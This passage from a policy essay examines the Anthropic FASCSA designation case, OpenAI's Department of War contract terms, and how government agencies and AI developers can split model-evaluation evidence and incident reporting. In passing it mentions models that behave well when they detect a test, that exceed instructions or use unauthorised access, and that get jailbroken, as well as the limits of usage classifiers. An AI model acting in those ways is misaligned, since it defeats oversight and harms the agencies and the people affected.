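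Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists two pieces of evidence behind the ruling: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a potential operation would violate its terms. Judge Lin's order makes both look weaker. The agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned one military use of Claude in a conversation with a contractor, but Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

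The department has better evidence in Michael's sworn account of a December 2025 meeting. He says Anthropic's leaders expected the department to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. If that is accurate, the department was right to reject the arrangement, because an officer facing an incoming attack should not have to call a software company for permission.

The majority is also right that training can build a supplier's policy into a model, and that the customer may have trouble predicting every refusal. But this is true of every frontier model with trained refusals. Under the frameworks described earlier, those refusals are among the safeguards a developer relies on before releasing a model that could help someone build a weapon. If the disease agency's questions concerned pathogens, the refusals were probably a side effect of that kind of safeguard.

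Under the ruling, the secretary can still ban a supplier over a refusal only after finding that the ban is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But since the supplier's motive no longer matters, a developer could be banned for a safeguard that its own safety review required. Congress could reduce that risk by exempting refusals that the developer disclosed before the sale, while leaving agencies free to buy something else.

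The exclusion remains in force. The department can keep making its contractors remove Anthropic's products from covered work, while a permanent injunction still blocks the other designation, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November, the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018.

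Neither court decided whether the government should use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and both accepted that the department could choose another supplier. The case is about how severely the government may treat a company that refuses, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would not stop the department from using another company's model for either purpose.

### OpenAI's agreement with the department

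OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of the measures against Anthropic. It published parts of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and added stricter wording on surveillance a few days later. Altman conceded that the company had rushed the announcement. The table compares OpenAI's published terms with the ones Anthropic wanted to keep.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
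|---|---|---|
| General permission | Most uses, with listed exceptions | "All lawful purposes" |
| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The model may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
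| Where the model runs | On systems that Anthropic cannot see into or control | In the cloud, with OpenAI's own safety systems and security-cleared staff |
| If the department breaks the terms | Anthropic can withdraw, if it finds out | OpenAI can end the contract, if it finds out |

OpenAI accepted the phrase that Anthropic had refused, then tried to limit what the phrase allows. Its surveillance clause is clearer than Anthropic's in one respect, because it mentions commercially bought data, which agencies can often obtain without a warrant. But it bans only "intentional" surveillance, so an agency that gathered Americans' messages while targeting foreigners could argue that it had not broken the clause.

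The weapons clause protects OpenAI less than it seems to. It requires human control only where another rule requires it, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve each shot. OpenAI says the contract preserves the standards in force when it was signed, which would prevent the Pentagon from loosening the clause by rewriting the directive. But the standards in force in February 2026 already allowed some autonomous weapons.

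OpenAI's decision to keep the model in the cloud may matter more in practice. It makes some autonomous weapons impractical, because a drone that has to work while the enemy is jamming its signals cannot depend on a distant data centre. But the model could still select targets for a weapon with a reliable connection.

OpenAI says it can run and update classifiers on the department's use and check for itself that the department respects the limits. It also says it will not provide models without safety training. If the arrangement works as described, OpenAI is better able to monitor and refuse requests than Anthropic was. It could also change a safeguard while the department was using the model, which is close to the power the government accused Anthropic of having. It therefore seems unlikely that the department objected to Anthropic mainly over technical control.

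A classifier has to judge a request mostly from its content. It might well flag an instruction to identify everyone at a protest. It would have much more trouble with a request to match two lists of phone locations, because the phones could belong to members of a foreign militia or residents of an Ohio suburb, and the analyst doesn't have to say which. Security-cleared staff could ask whose phones they are, but OpenAI has not shown that these staff see individual requests or can insist on an answer.

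In an internal memo that Judge Lin's order describes, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". He was criticising a rival that had just won work Anthropic was losing. The criticism has some substance where the deal's limits depend on department policy, but Anthropic's own contract gave it no way to observe the department's use.

### Who should set the limits

The argument for letting elected governments decide is strongest if one imagines a supplier with different values. A company might refuse to let its model help enforce civil rights law, or withdraw support from an ally during a war because its chief executive disapproved, and the public could not vote that executive out. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the conservative America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline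 its business. He objects when a supplier of critical systems keeps control over lawful military uses, because the military then cannot be sure what the system will do.

This is a good argument against giving Anthropic the final say. But the rule Anthropic rejected came from a Hegseth memo, and Congress had not voted on either disputed use. The main rule on autonomous weapons was the department's own directive, which the department can rewrite. On surveillance, the law let agencies buy much of the personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. Limiting the military to lawful uses therefore did little to restrict it in the two areas Anthropic cared about.

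Defenders of the supplier can point out that refusing to sell a product for a particular use is an ordinary right. Drug companies made lethal injections harder to carry out by refusing to sell their products for executions, though some states found other suppliers or methods. A supplier also knows how its product fails, and it can act in a week while a legislature takes years. At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government could simply choose not to buy Claude if the model didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

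Anthropic's refusal put two obscure contract terms on the front pages and probably helped get OpenAI's surveillance clause tightened within days. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic. But a refusal restrains a government only while the alternatives are clearly worse. Hegseth had already told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, and he was right for at least part of the work.

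The D.C. Circuit has since made refusing much riskier. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, who warned that contractors must now agree to the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat. She thought Congress meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports that Anthropic makes a similar point in its request for a rehearing. If the ruling stands, a cautious company may keep its concerns to itself, and the government would lose useful warnings about the model as well as unwelcome opinions about policy.

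Congress can bind every supplier and every agency at once. A statute could specify whether "surveillance" includes analysing data the government has bought, and what a person must know and do before a weapon fires. It could require agencies to keep logs that inspectors and the congressional intelligence committees can read. Unlike a contract with Anthropic or OpenAI, it would still apply if an agency changed suppliers.

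Congress is slow, though, and a vague statute would return the decision to the department. Robodebt also shows that a law is not enough by itself, because the scheme was already illegal. A legislature that sets limits must also ensure that someone outside the agency can see what it does.

Legislation still seems the right way to set limits on government use, and a supplier's refusal is best used to give legislators time to act. Anthropic had good reason to say that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons, and it should have been able to say so and lose the contract without losing its other customers. Its view of surveillance law deserved to be heard in Congress, but a contract between two parties is a poor way to decide what the government may do to everyone else.

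### What oversight of use cannot find

The developer's review is still just as necessary. An inspector could read every file in a benefits agency and confirm that each claimant got a hearing, but not learn that the model could write a working attack on the agency's browser, because the agency would never have asked it to.

Weak safeguards are just as hard to detect from the agency's side. If no caseworker tries to jailbreak the model, the records will contain no jailbreaks, whether the safeguards are excellent or useless. The safeguards might not be tested until someone with a stolen staff login tries to misuse the model.

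Small pilots can also miss rare misbehaviour. In OpenAI's replayed coding tasks with Astra, the more serious kinds occurred in about one case in 1,600. If they were as common in an agency, a pilot of 1,000 tasks would have a slightly better than even chance of showing none. If the agency then introduced the model across an office that handles 100,000 tasks a month, it could expect about 60 instances in the first month.

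The Defense Department tests models more than most agencies do. Before using each new Claude model in operations, the department and its cloud providers give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of people and earlier models. Anthropic does not supervise these tests. They are a good way to find out whether the model suits the job, but prompts based on ordinary work are unlikely to reveal an ability that nobody at the department needs, or a model that behaves well because it detects signs of a test.

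A developer has the unrestricted models, specialists and computing time needed to find those problems. Government testers such as AISI have some of these, but a county welfare office has none.

### Dividing the evidence

An agency can save a lot of work by relying on the developer for some evidence, as long as it knows what that evidence does not cover.

| Subject | What the agency can take from the developer | What the agency must test or decide |
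|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | Test results, capability ratings and outside evaluators' findings | Whether its own data and tools would make the model more dangerous |
| Resistance to misuse | Jailbreak results and known weaknesses | Whether someone with a staff login can get past the safeguards in its own set-up |
| Unauthorised actions | Alignment tests and past incidents | What the model can reach, and whether staff can stop it quickly |
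| Accuracy in the task | Background information only | Error rates on a random sample of real cases, overall and for different groups |
| Effect on decisions | Nothing | Whether staff correct the model's mistakes or simply accept them |
| Legality and fairness | Nothing | Legal authority, notice, explanation and appeal |

The agency should first check that the developer tested the version it is buying. The disease agency had trouble because it was using the commercial Claude instead of the government version. Relying on the public product's jailbreak results when buying a government version would be more dangerous, because the government version may refuse fewer requests and have weaker monitoring, so those results could make it look safer than it is. The agency should ask for results from the same version with the same safeguards, and repeat the most important tests if the developer has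 none.

It also needs to know when the developer's evidence is out of date. The table lists a workable minimum that each side should report, and an agency could write most of it into a contract.

| Event | Who reports it, and when | What the other side can then do |
|---|---|---|
| The model exceeds its instructions or uses access nobody gave it | The agency, at once | Look for the same behaviour among other customers |
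| Someone gets past the safeguards | The agency, at once | Fix the weakness and check for earlier cases |
| Errors fall mostly on one group of people | The agency, once it has confirmed the pattern | Look for a cause in the model, while the agency reopens the affected cases |
| The developer changes the model, its refusals or its classifiers | The developer, before the change | Repeat the agency's tests and delay the update if they fail |
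| The developer raises the model's capability rating or finds it misbehaving elsewhere | The developer, before its investigation is complete | Restrict the model's access or suspend it |
| The developer's own agent enters the agency's systems | The developer, at once, to a security contact agreed in advance | Close the flaw and check what the agent read |

Model updates need particular attention because a developer may not run a new capability review for an update it considers minor. Suppose an update makes a fraud model flag 7 per cent of honest claims instead of 5 per cent. Among 990,000 honest claims, that would put another 19,800 people under suspicion. The update would not bring the model closer to a threshold for hacking or biological weapons, so the developer might never notice the higher error rate.

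The agency can catch a change of this size by running both versions on a saved set of 2,000 past claims that investigators have confirmed to be honest. It would expect about 100 flags from the old version and 140 from the new one, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. The contract should therefore give the agency the right to keep the old version running until the comparison is finished, as well as advance notice.

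The last row is for cases like the Medicare breach. An agency in that position may not be the developer's customer, so it may have no contract that requires the developer to warn it. The duty to warn should therefore come from law.

Reporting is hardest on classified networks, where the agency may be unable to show the developer the prompts that caused a problem. The developer still needs enough detail to repair the model, so the agency can describe the failure in general terms, such as "the model searched a database outside the task", or have the developer's security-cleared staff examine the record on site. The agency's inspector general should receive the full report, so that the developer is not the only outsider to know if the agency was using the model unlawfully.
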